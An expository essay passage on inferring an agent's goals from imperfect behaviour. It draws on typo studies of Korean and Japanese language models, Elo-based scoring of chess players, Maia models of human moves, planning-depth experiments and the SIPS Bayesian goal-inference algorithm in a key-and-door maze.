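Typing errors that produce another valid form are also a problem for large language models. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, studied Korean, where several keystrokes combine into one written syllable. A wrong keystroke can either visibly break the syllable apart or turn it into a different valid one. An automatic grammar corrector repaired some of the broken syllables but could leave the valid but wrong ones unchanged. The models' accuracy on exam questions fell by up to 10 percentage points when a quarter of the syllables contained errors.

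Lee and Lee then trained a simple classifier to detect typos from the models' internal activity. Given a mistyped question and a clean one, it rated the mistyped one as more likely to contain a typo 97% to 99% of the time when the typist had swapped letters within a syllable. It did so 84% to 92% of the time when the typist had dropped a final consonant, which always leaves a valid syllable.

Context can make up for this. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested 11 models on Japanese, which people usually type by sound before software converts it into characters. The sound "sanka" can become the word for "participation" or "oxidation". Choosing the wrong word, like typing "horse" for "house", had little effect on accuracy. Swapped keys reduced accuracy more, because "sanak" converts into nonsense and the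 model has to work out both the intended word and how the conversion changed it.

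## Chess players who lose

A typist gets most of the letters right, so the result still resembles the intended word, but a chess player can fail completely. She will lose to a much stronger opponent, and probably lose the rematch too, but nobody who watches her concludes that she wanted to lose.

The Elo system, the standard way of rating chess players, predicts how one-sided such a match will be. If the opponent's rating is $D$ points higher than hers, her expected score per game is

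$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. With a gap of 1,200 points, roughly that between a club player and a world champion, $E = 1/1{,}001$. She can expect about one point in 1,001 games.

### Judging the result and judging the policy

If the observer learns only that she lost one game, the result is no evidence about her goal. To score the goal "win", the observer finds the share of baseline policies that would have done at least as well as she did. No policy can do worse than lose, so the share is 1 and $g = 0$. The goal "lose" fits the result perfectly, but it also scores close to 0, because nearly every policy in a baseline of random movers would have lost to this opponent too.

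Each additional result helps the observer only slightly. Over 1,001 games, a player who is trying gets about one point more than a player who throws every game, so the observer would need thousands of games to tell them apart with any confidence. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, notes that a professional may consider 50 games in a year a lot. At that rate, 1,001 games take 20 years. The shortage of games is one of his reasons for judging players by their decisions, along with the fact that results depend on luck and the opponent's strength.

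The competence score also doesn't depend on the result of the game, since the definition in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* compares policies by their expected results. A player's expected result depends on which opponents she might meet. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to the champion, who is rated 1,200 points above her, an opponent at her own level, and one rated 400 points below her. The Elo formula gives her 0.001, 0.5 and 0.909 points against them, an average of 0.47. Someone who picks legal moves at random would lose nearly every game to all three. Even if the prior contained only the champion, her expected one point in 1,001 games would be far more than a random mover would expect to score.

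### Scoring forty moves

In practice, the observer has to estimate the policy from the moves of one game. In an invented example, a player makes 40 moves, with about 30 legal choices each time. A chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human, ranks the choices. The player picks one of the engine's top three on 28 moves and one of its bottom three on 2 moves, and she loses.

A random mover picks from the top three with probability 1/10 on each turn, so about 4 times in 40. The probability of doing so at least 28 times is

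$$\sum_{k=28}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{40-k} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-19}$$

which gives "win" a competence score of about 62 bits. For "lose", we count moves from the bottom three instead. A random mover picks at least two of those with probability 0.92, so the score is about 0.1 bit. The two goals are about equally complex, since a program that can recognise checkmate only needs to be told which side should suffer it. "Win" therefore leads by about 62 bits, in a game that she lost.

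Much weaker play would still be enough:

| Moves from the top three, out of 40 | Score for "win" |
|---|---|
| 4 (typical of a random mover) | 0.8 bits |
| 10 | 7.6 bits |
| 20 | 32.3 bits |
| 28 | 62.4 bits |
| 40 | 132.9 bits |

This calculation uses move quality as a stand-in for expected utility, but the two can differ. A player who makes 39 excellent moves and one that gives away her queen gets a nearly perfect score, even though she has probably lost the game. A move's rank among the engine's choices can be a poor measure of its quality. When the only sensible move is to recapture a piece, the second and third choices may be blunders, while in a quiet position the tenth may be good. Engines also assume strong replies, so against a beginner, a trap that a strong player would see may win more often than the engine's top choice.

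The score also depends on the number of legal moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 as a conservative estimate of the average. With 20 legal moves instead of 30, a random mover picks one of the top three more often, so the score for "win" drops to 47 bits, which doesn't change the conclusion.

#### The same calculation with real players

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, measured how well players at different levels choose their moves. They collected tournament games between players whose ratings were both close to the same round number, and used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 legal moves in each position. Each level had at least 5,000 positions. They skipped the first eight moves of every game and any position where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

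Players rated 1,600 chose the engine's top move 42.9% of the time, and players rated 2,700 chose it 56.3% of the time. A player choosing at random among 30 moves would match it about 3% of the time. Over 40 moves, the two groups' rates give about 17 and 23 matches, or about 48 and 77 bits of evidence for trying to win over moving at random. So an ordinary game by the club player who can expect one point in 1,001 games against a champion would still provide about 48 bits of evidence that she is trying to win. A game against the champion would probably provide less, because Regan and Haworth found that people make larger errors when they are behind.

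They also fitted a model of how people choose. Let $\delta_i$ be how much worse move $i$ is than the best move, on a scale that shrinks differences when one side is well ahead. The model computes

$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}, \qquad p_i = p_0^{\,1/y_i}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of the best move and $p_i$ that of move $i$. A move as good as the best has $y_i = 1$ and is equally likely. If the best move has probability 0.5, a move with $y_i = 0.5$ has probability 0.25. The parameter $s$ is the smallest difference in quality that the player reliably notices, more or less, and $c$ controls how consistently they avoid moves that they can tell are bad. The fitted $s$ fell from 0.168 at a rating of 1,600 to 0.080 at 2,700.

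This model is related to the Boltzmann model. It treats each move as a separate choice, although Regan and Haworth acknowledge that real players' moves are often part of a plan.

### Rivals that are harder to rule out

The hypothesis that a player is trying to lose is easy to rule out, because such a player would avoid nearly every good move. Other goals are harder to distinguish from winning because they lead to most of the same moves.

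A losing player might be trying to win material rather than the game. Extra pieces usually help to win, so a player who only wanted to capture things would often play well. The two goals favour different moves when a capture would let the opponent give checkmate, or when winning requires a sacrifice. Suppose a player can either take a free queen or give checkmate at once. If she gives checkmate, she has chosen one move out of 30, which provides up to 4.9 bits of evidence that her goal is to win and none that it is to win material. If she takes the queen, she may not have seen the checkmate. The observer therefore learns most from positions where both options are easy for her to see.

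Another possible goal is to play fast. In online chess, a player whose clock runs out loses, so hurrying also partly serves the goal of winning. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, left the fastest games out of their data because players in them often care more about the clock than about good moves. Longer games would separate these goals, because a player who wants to win will use the extra time if given half an hour instead of three minutes, while one who just enjoys speed will move as quickly as before.

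Some players attack because it's fun. Suppose a tenth of legal moves are attacking moves and a player chooses 12 of them in 40 turns. That is three times as many as a random mover would choose, and it gives about 11 bits of evidence for the goal "attack". This is real evidence about what she enjoys, but much weaker than the 62 bits for winning. The best description may well be "win, preferably by attacking". To find out which part matters more to her, the observer needs positions where it's clear that a quiet move wins and an attack doesn't.

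A chess player's taste, such as a preference for attacking, can be measured. *Matilda* (2026) reports that earlier researchers could predict an individual's moves after seeing only about 20 of their games. The program it describes starts from the moves typical of a player's rating and models only how the individual departs from them, which is meant to separate style from strength. An observer could look for a preference for attacking in those departures without mistaking weak play for a preference.

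### Predicting what people will play

The score shows that weak players choose far better than chance, but it doesn't show much about which mistakes they make. A natural guess is that a weak player is like a strong player who stops thinking too soon. Chess websites have long made their engines beatable by limiting how many moves ahead the engines can search.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether limiting an engine's search depth makes it play like a human. They sorted games from the website Lichess by player rating and used 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each with a different depth limit, to predict the players' moves. The versions were right 33% to 41% of the time. Every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, including the versions that searched only one move deep. The strongest version was generally the best predictor even for fairly weak players,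 although it played far better than they did. So limiting an engine's search makes it worse at chess without making it play much like a beginner.

They then trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict human moves directly, one for each band of ratings from 1,100 to 1,900. Each learned from 12 million games. Their accuracy ranged from 46% to 52.9%, and each was most accurate on players near the level it had learned from. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search to these networks, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

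*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as an input. Monroe and colleagues then built Maia-3, and compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games:

| Program | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia (the network nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
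| Allie, which reads the whole game and searches | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Much of the improvement comes from using more than the current position. People follow plans, and their recent moves help reveal those plans, even though the current position in principle contains everything a player needs to choose well. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when the network was also given the previous seven positions, and that going back further added no significant improvement. The program in *Otter* (2026) predicts 47.6% of moves from the position alone, and 55.2% in its full version, which also uses the clock and the game so far.

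No program will predict close to 100% of a player's moves. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same amateur won't always make the same move in the same position. A program that gives one move a 40% chance and another 35% may describe such a player perfectly, yet its top choice will be wrong most of the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual accuracy measure for ignoring this variability.

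### How far ahead players look

The failure of weakened engines leaves open the possibility that people do search, but from a different starting point and with a different sense of which moves deserve attention. This is hard to measure in chess because the game is so complicated, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins.

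Van Opheusden and colleagues' model of a player quickly scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row. It uses these scores to explore the most promising continuations and drop those that look bad. The model makes mistakes because it stops searching at some point, because its scores are noisy, and because it sometimes leaves a pattern out of its count. The researchers compared it with 22 alternatives and found that they needed the pattern counts, the search and the omissions to predict people's choices.

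In one experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. By the Elo formula, they would have scored about 63% against their former selves. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46. Their judgement of positions didn't improve. The same two changes appeared in 1,000 users of a mobile app, whose judgement also improved, perhaps because it started out worse.

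Another 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned further ahead but didn't play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit. An observer who assumed that more thinking always leads to better moves would have misjudged these players.

The fitted planning depth of four to six moves is higher than players themselves report. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the later moves in the model's plans are vague, and that the model often keeps searching after its choice is effectively settled. A better stopping rule lowers the estimates, but experts still plan further ahead than novices. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, relate the study to an old debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The results are consistent with both,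 because the better players were also better at remembering the patterns that the model relies on. Recognising those patterns faster would leave them more time to search.

### Inferring the goal and the budget together

Everything so far has assumed that the players want to win. An observer who doesn't know the goal has a harder problem, because a strange choice might reflect a strange goal or a short search. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) proposed a way to infer the goal and the length of the search together.

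In one example, an agent in a maze can go to an orange star or a blue star. It goes to the orange star when both are easy to reach, but to the blue one when the way to the orange star is hard to find, even though that path isn't any longer than before. If the agent plans perfectly, no fixed preference between the stars explains both choices. The Boltzmann model can't explain them either, because it makes the choice depend only on what the paths are worth, not on how hard they are to find. An agent that prefers orange but can only search a few steps ahead would make both choices.

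The method works as follows.

1. The observer picks a planning procedure that can stop at any time and still give an answer, such as a search that goes one step deeper on each round. The number of rounds is the agent's budget, $\beta$.
2. Each agent, or group of similar agents, has its own probability distribution over budgets, $p(\beta \mid \eta_i)$, where $\eta_i$ stands for the numbers that describe it. The agent draws a budget from this distribution each time it acts.
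3. For any candidate reward function $R_\theta$ and any budget, running the procedure gives the probability of each action $a$ in situation $s$.
4. The observer doesn't know which budget the agent used, so they average over all of them:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{\beta} p(\beta \mid \eta_i)\; \pi(a \mid s; R_\theta, \beta)$$

5. The observer then searches for the $\theta$ and $\eta_i$ that make the recorded actions most probable.

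Step 4 needs only one long run to cover every budget, because a search that reaches depth 10 has already passed through depths 1 to 9. The budget plays a similar role to the penalty on computation in Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence, but here the observer estimates the budget from behaviour.

Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, in mazes with five exits, each worth a different reward. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The test was easy in one respect, because the agents planned in the way the method assumed. Since the inferred budgets were nearly right, Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came from the inferred rewards. If so, the method inferred goals less accurately than budgets, even in ideal conditions.

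The next test was a language game with human players. A speaker sees three colours and has to describe one so that a listener can pick it out. The speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a clearer purple. Here the budget is the number of times the speaker reasons about how the listener will understand the words. With a budget fitted for each level of player skill, the method guessed the intended colour from the speaker's words 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version and 83.3% for a model with no such reasoning. With budgets fitted by the difficulty of the colours instead, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version. The budgets still made sense, with the weakest players coming out as entirely literal and the stronger ones as a mixture.

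Jacob and colleagues started with a network that imitates human chess moves and added a search guided by it. The budget was the number of positions searched. Imitation alone predicted 42.06% of moves. A fixed search raised this to 43.64%, and budgets fitted to players' ratings raised it to 44.17%. The best competing method, which adjusts how far the search may stray from the imitated moves, reached 43.84%. Fitted budgets therefore predicted only about 40 more moves than that method on a test set of about 12,000, which is too small a lead to make much of. Search improved predictions here but had worsened Maia's, so the details of how the search uses the imitated moves evidently matter.

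The fitted budgets are more informative than the small gain in accuracy. They were larger for higher-rated players, against stronger opponents, and in games with more time. We'd expect this of people who want to win and think harder when they need to or have time to. It counts against "play fast" as a general explanation of bad moves, since people with that goal would leave the extra time unused.

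But Jacob and colleagues assumed that every chess player was trying to win, rather than inferring that goal. They learned from the data how good each position was for winning, then fitted only the budgets. They didn't test whether the goal of winning material, with a large budget, would have predicted the moves as well as the goal of winning the game, with a small one.

### Random errors and repeated ones

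The position on the board helps quite a lot in predicting chess mistakes, which it wouldn't if they were as random as slips of the finger. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, defined as making a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set where half the moves were blunders, it was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board and 71.7% when also given information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. For positions that many people had faced, another network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of those players had blundered.

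In some positions, better players even make more mistakes than weaker ones. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found this in several common endgame positions, though one would expect stronger players to make fewer mistakes in most of them. Computers have solved these endgames completely, so there is no doubt about which moves are mistakes. The players didn't seem to be blundering deliberately for the sake of the wider game. Perhaps the better players had learned a rule of thumb that fails in those positions.

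Regan and Haworth found a small sign that players search shallowly. When Rybka rated several moves as equally good, players chose the first on its list noticeably more often than the others. Engines search one level deeper at a time and use earlier results to order the moves, so Regan and Haworth suspect the first move had looked better at the shallowest levels. Players may have stopped searching at about that depth.

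The most detailed evidence about repeated mistakes comes from Maia-2, a model of chess players. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They defined 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. In 93.6% of the positions, Maia-2 mishandled at least one concept at the low setting that it handled correctly at the high one. With 172 concepts, some of these matches are probably coincidences, but the errors do seem to correspond to identifiable chess concepts.

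People miss the same things repeatedly, but this may be too little evidence to favour another goal. In the case of "definately", ten identical misspellings were strong evidence that the typist meant to type the a. But suppose a chess player has failed to prevent a knight fork (an attack by a knight on two pieces at once) in all 20 games where one was threatened. If only 3 of her 30 legal moves would prevent a fork, a player moving at random would fail to prevent it 90% of the time, and would fail all 20 times with probability 0.12. The goal "get forked" therefore gains only about 3 bits over random play. Picking out one concept from a list of 172 alone takes 7.4 bits, so the goal's net score is negative.

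The typist had to hit one particular key out of 25 wrong ones each time, whereas the chess player only had to overlook a threat, and most moves leave most threats unanswered. Her record would be evidence that she wanted to be forked if she had sought out forks, for example by moving her king to the one square where a knight could attack both it and her queen. If only one of 30 available moves did this each time, choosing it 20 times would give about 98 bits of evidence.

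Some common mistakes do favour a particular move. Beginners take "poisoned" pawns, which look free but lead to the loss of a piece a few moves later. If a player takes one on ten occasions, each time choosing it from 30 possible moves, the goal "win material now" gains about 49 bits of evidence. A player who wants to win but searches only one move ahead would take the same pawns. Like any planner with a short horizon, she would also sometimes give up something she will need later. The two goals predict the same moves as long as the loss comes later than she can search.

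The two players behave differently once they can see the punishment. Someone who wants to win will leave the pawn alone if taking it allows an obvious checkmate, or after a friend has shown her the trap. Someone who just likes taking pawns will take it anyway. This is Kosoy's point about irrationality, that people tend to stop making a mistake once they recognise it. An observer with enough games can look for the same change without intervening, by checking whether the player declines more poisoned pawns when the trap is shorter or when she has more time to think.

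A good imitation of a weak player is harder to detect. Jiao and colleagues found that Maia-2's internal activity represents the 172 concepts almost equally well at every rating. By retraining only its last layer, they raised its rate of finding the best move at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. This result may not apply to human beginners, but it shows that a system can play weak moves even when it has the information for much better ones. Maia-2's makers trained it to match what people play, including their mistakes. Its moves alone would score well for the goal "win", because the people it copies were trying to win.

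Human hustlers do something similar when they lose a few low-stakes games to a stranger before suggesting a bet. Those games would look just like those of a weak player doing her best, and any score based on them would be wrong about both the hustler's skill and his goal. His policy also covers how he plays once the bet is made, but the observer has no sample of that play until then.

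## A planner that uses up its only key

The chess studies estimated how far players search, but treated the players' goal as known. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built an observer that infers an agent's goal while allowing for its limited search, even when the agent ruins its own chances of reaching that goal.

Their main test is a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. An agent moves around a maze that contains a red, a yellow and a blue gem, and it wants one of them. Locked doors block some of the routes. Each key opens one door and then disappears, so an agent that opens the wrong door may never reach its gem. The observer sees the whole maze and every step taken, but doesn't know which gem the agent wants.

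### A detour and a dead end

In one example, the agent wants the blue gem, which takes two keys. It picks up only one before opening the first door and has to go back for the other. The observer's beliefs change as follows.

1. At the start, it is uncertain between the three gems.
2. The agent picks up the first key. It wouldn't need a key for the red gem, and yellow becomes the favourite.
3. The agent passes the second key and opens the first door. Yellow becomes more likely still, because an agent that wanted the blue gem should have taken both keys.
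4. Around step 18 the agent turns back towards the second key. An agent heading for the yellow gem would have no use for it, so the observer switches to blue.

The observer is wrong for several steps, but this is hardly a flaw, because the agent behaved as if it wanted the yellow gem until it turned back.

In the other example, the agent can't undo its mistake. It wants the blue gem again, and needs two keys from the bottom of the maze to reach it. When it picks up its first key, all three gems are still possible goals. It then walks past the door to the red gem, which makes red unlikely. At step 19 it ignores the keys at the bottom and turns towards the first door guarding the blue gem, and the observer concludes that blue is the most likely goal. At step 21 the agent uses its only key on that door. It can no longer reach the blue gem, but the observer still believes that blue was its goal.

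This conclusion makes sense if the agent looks only a short way ahead and judges its progress by its distance from the gem it wants. Opening the door brings it closer to the blue gem but not to the other two, so the move is good evidence that the agent wanted the blue gem, even though it ruins the agent's plan.

### How the agent plans

The observer's model of the agent is a short program that makes some random choices. It has three parts:

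$$g \sim P(g), \qquad p_t \sim P(p_t \mid s_t, p_{t-1}, g), \qquad a_t \sim P(a_t \mid s_t, p_t)$$

The agent first receives a goal $g$ from a prior that gives each gem a probability of one third. At each step $t$ it considers the state of the maze, $s_t$, and its existing plan, $p_{t-1}$, and either keeps the plan or extends it. Then it takes the action $a_t$ that the plan prescribes. This last step has no noise, so all the agent's errors come from planning rather than from random slips in carrying out the plan.

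The agent plans only when its old plan has run out or when it finds itself in a state that the plan didn't anticipate. It begins by drawing a budget $\eta$, the maximum number of states it will explore, from a negative binomial distribution:

$$P(\eta = k) = \binom{k+r-1}{k}\,(1-q)^r\, q^k$$

After each state, the agent continues with probability $q$, and the search ends at the $r$-th failure to continue. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly used $r = 2$ and $q = 0.95$, which gives an average budget of 38 states. With these settings, about 12% of searches cover ten states or fewer and under 4% reach a hundred. The budget plays much the same role as the one Jacob and colleagues fitted to chess players.

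The search itself is a noisy version of A*, a standard method for finding short paths. A* gives each state $s$ an estimated total cost,

$$f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting to $s$ and $h(s,g)$ is a rough guess, called a heuristic, at the remaining cost of reaching the goal. Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest $f$ next. The noisy version chooses at random, with probability

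$$P_{\text{expand}}(s) \propto \exp\!\big(-f(s,g)/\gamma\big)$$

A higher $\gamma$ makes the search more erratic. Suppose one state has an estimated cost two steps higher than another. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the agent is about 55 times less likely to explore the worse state. At the usual setting of $\gamma = 0.1$, it is hundreds of millions of times less likely, so the noise does little except break ties. Most of the agent's mistakes must therefore come from its small budget and crude heuristic.

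When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the last state it selected, which is usually promising, and plans again once it gets there.

In the dead-end example, the heuristic is the length of the path to the gem, ignoring doors. To an agent that uses it, a square just beyond the first door looks better than a square near the keys at the bottom, because it's closer to the gem. The agent has to search past that point to discover that it can't get any further, and its budget may run out first.

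### Working back to the goal

To find the probability of each gem exactly, the observer would have to add up every combination of plans that could have produced what it saw:

$$P(g \mid o_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \sum_{s,\,a,\,p}\, \prod_{\tau} P(o_{\tau+1} \mid s_{\tau+1})\, P(s_{\tau+1} \mid s_\tau, a_\tau)\, P(a_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_\tau)\, P(p_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_{\tau-1}, g)$$

Here $o_{1:t}$ are the observations so far. There are too many combinations to add up, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate the sum with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It keeps a collection of guesses, called particles, each made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it, such as "the blue gem, through the door on the right".

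1. SIPS draws the initial goals from the prior. The two examples used 30 particles for each gem.
2. At each step, it extends every particle by one action. If a particle's plan has run out, SIPS runs the agent's planner to continue it.
3. It compares the result with what the agent really did, and reweights the particle accordingly.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it resamples, copying the heavy particles and dropping the light ones.
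5. After resampling, it tries to improve the particles with "rejuvenation" moves.

The probability of a gem is the combined weight of the particles that have it as their goal.

The reweighting step is strict, although SIPS allows for a little observation noise so that a plan that is almost right can survive. Under the paper's settings, a particle that places the agent one square from its true position has its weight divided by about 3,000 (11.5 bits). A particle that is wrong about a simple fact, such as whether the agent has picked up a key, has its weight divided by 19. A few steps can therefore be enough to identify the goal, provided that the candidate goals lead to different plans.

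This strictness is also why the algorithm needs rejuvenation. In the detour, the particles for the blue gem match the agent's moves poorly while it seems to be heading for the yellow one, and resampling may remove all of them. One rejuvenation move proposes a new goal for a particle, favouring goals close to the agent's current position, so a goal that SIPS has dropped can return. The other replans from about the point where a particle's plan departed from the agent's real path. SIPS accepts or rejects each proposal by the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a standard way of making such changes without distorting the probabilities.

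SIPS is fast because it plans only when the imagined agent would. Earlier methods typically had to solve the whole maze for each gem before they could interpret the agent's first step.

### What goes wrong with optimal plans

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two older methods that make different assumptions about mistakes.

One was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which works out the best action for every gem from every position and then assumes that the agent acts with Boltzmann noise. It therefore treats the agent as a perfect planner with unsteady hands. The other method, plan recognition as planning, assumes that longer plans are less likely:

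$$P(p \mid g) \propto e^{-\beta\,(|p| - |p^*_g|)}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of the plan and $|p^*_g|$ is the length of the best plan for that goal. With $\beta = 1$, as in the examples, a ten-step detour makes a goal about 22,000 times less likely.

In the detour, that penalty applies to the blue gem, the agent's true goal. Once the agent has left the second key behind, every remaining route to the blue gem is much longer than the best one would have been. Plan recognition therefore assigns too high a probability to the yellow gem, and blue's probability stays low for many steps after the agent turns back.

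The Boltzmann observer is slow to switch for a different reason. It discounts future rewards by 10% per step, so a gem 25 steps away has little present value, and one step towards or away from it makes little difference. With the noise setting in the examples, an agent is about 1.9 times as likely to step towards a gem five steps away as to step away from it, but only 1.08 times as likely when the gem is 25 steps away. When the agent turns back, the observer can therefore easily treat this as random movement on the way to the yellow gem. Discounting also biases the observer towards nearby goals. In the first nine steps of the detour, it favours the red gem only because that gem is closest.

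Both methods do worse in the dead end. The Boltzmann observer settles on red, and continues to favour it after the agent has spent its key on the way to blue. Its beliefs then stop changing, because the agent can't reach any gem and all actions look equally pointless. Plan recognition assumes that the agent can always reach every goal. When this assumption fails, the method returns to equal probabilities for the three gems, even though it had already ruled out red. In another failed run, it inferred that the agent wanted the yellow gem, the only one still within reach, treating the result of the agent's mistake as its goal.

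### How well it worked

The quantitative tests covered the key puzzle and three other tasks. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger to one of three places. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, a hacker pursues one of 20 sets of attacks on up to ten servers. For runs with imperfect planning, the table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the run, and the average computing time per step. The Boltzmann observer in the table had an advantage it couldn't have in practice, because it received the recorded runs in advance and could concentrate its calculations on them.

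| Task | SIPS | Boltzmann, with advance access | Plan recognition | SIPS, seconds per step | Plan recognition, seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67% | 79% | 100% | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 70% | 75% | 83% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Block Words | 97% | 93% | 100% | 4.4 | 39 |
| Intrusion Detection | 80% | 100% | 100% | 27 | 330 |

Without advance access, the Boltzmann observer did no better than chance on the key puzzle and on Intrusion Detection, and it took over two minutes per step on the puzzle. SIPS was clearly better than this realistic version on every task except Taxi. But plan recognition was the most accurate method on every task, even though SIPS's own agent model generated the runs, using the settings that SIPS assumed.

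Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that most of these tasks don't allow irreversible failures, so the averages can't show what SIPS does best. They also ran these tests without the rejuvenation moves, which are hard to tune and slow the algorithm down. Both points are fair, but they leave only a few worked examples as evidence that SIPS copes with dead ends. The table mainly shows that SIPS gets reasonable answers with much less computation than plan recognition.

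A small pilot study comparing SIPS with people is more encouraging. Participants (eight according to the main text, five according to the supplement) watched ten runs, six of which involved clear detours or failures, and rated how likely each gem was to be the goal as the run went on. Across all ten runs, SIPS's probabilities correlated with the average human rating at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer with advance access. In the detour, people's ratings shifted at the same point as SIPS's probabilities, and the correlation was 0.99.

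The paper also tested SIPS when its model of how the agent plans was wrong. With five real people solving the puzzles, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time on the key puzzle and 73% on Block Words, about as well as with simulated agents. It did worse when its model overestimated how far the agent searched. For agents that explored only eight states on average, SIPS was right 73% of the time on the key puzzle when its model used that figure, but 53% when it used the usual 38.

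Some behaviour is uninformative even to an observer with the right model. Agents in Block Words behaved highly randomly when they used a very poor heuristic that only counted the missing parts of the goal. SIPS found their goal 37% of the time when it assumed the right heuristic and 43% when it assumed the wrong one.

### A model of errors or a ranking of policies

The competence score doesn't need any of this machinery, but it gives no answer in the dead end, because a policy that never gets the gem scores zero. In the chess game, we could use the quality of the moves in place of the result. That doesn't help much here, because the move that reveals the goal is about the worst one available for achieving it.

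The observer could fix this by using a prior that covers many mazes instead of one. Suppose the agent's policy gets the blue gem in 60 out of 100 similar mazes, and only one baseline policy in a million does as well. The score for "get the blue gem" is then about 20 bits, and the failure in this maze lowers it only slightly. But the observer has seen only one maze, so they have to guess what the agent would do in the other 99. They can use a model of the agent's planning for this, because it predicts what the agent would do in any maze. The observer can therefore combine the two approaches by predicting the policy with the planning model and then scoring it.

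The planning model adds an explanation of the mistake. It distinguishes an agent that wants the gem but can't plan far enough ahead from one that doesn't want it, and it predicts that the first would collect the keys if it had a larger planning budget. It also uses the kind of mistake as evidence, which the score can't do because it depends only on expected utility.

However, SIPS can make confident errors when its model of the agent is wrong. The modelled agent never slips, so SIPS treats a random step in the wrong direction as part of some plan. On the key puzzle, its accuracy fell to 58% for simulated agents with noisy actions. (A later extension of the model allows for mistaken actions and mistaken goals.) The competence score would handle such agents unchanged, since it requires no assumption about the source of errors. When its own assumptions are poor, such as an all-or-nothing utility,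 it will often just produce a tie, but a bad baseline or prior can also lead to a wrong answer.

The original model also assumes that the agent can see the whole maze. An agent that didn't know about the keys at the bottom might have used its key in the same way, and SIPS would have inferred the right goal but the wrong reason for the failure. If the agent had instead believed that the red gem was behind that door, SIPS would have got the goal wrong as well. Inverse planning methods, which use a model of planning to infer goals from actions, can also infer beliefs. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes this as particularly relevant when an action is rational given a false belief.

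Finally, SIPS can infer only the goals on its list. An agent whose goal was just to open doors would have done well in the dead-end maze, but SIPS could only have inferred that it wanted a gem. The net score at least allows "open that door" as a rival goal, and applies a penalty for its complexity.

### Faster observers and simpler agents

By 2024 the method was much faster. Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* (2024) reports 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor, and 13 milliseconds per step on a key puzzle that took nearly a second per step in 2020. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) lets SIPS propose goals as it goes along. In Block Words, for example, an "i" on top of an "n" suggests that the agent is spelling "pink". According to Zhi-Xuan, this version matches exact calculation over up to 800 goals, in as little as 0.08 seconds per action.

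In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, the agent uses a limited search around its current position to estimate how good each action is, then chooses among the actions with Boltzmann noise. The earlier agent drew a random budget and then followed a fixed plan. The new agent can still be short-sighted because its search is limited, but it can now also slip.

Some later systems drop the limits on planning. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which turns written stories into planning problems, calculates the cost of the best possible plan and adds Boltzmann noise. The paper acknowledges that this covers only unsystematic errors and leaves out other kinds of approximate rationality. If a move makes the blue gem unreachable, the best plan after that move has an infinite cost, so the model gives an agent that wants the blue gem zero probability of making the move. An observer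 using this model would rule out the true goal just when SIPS becomes confident of it.

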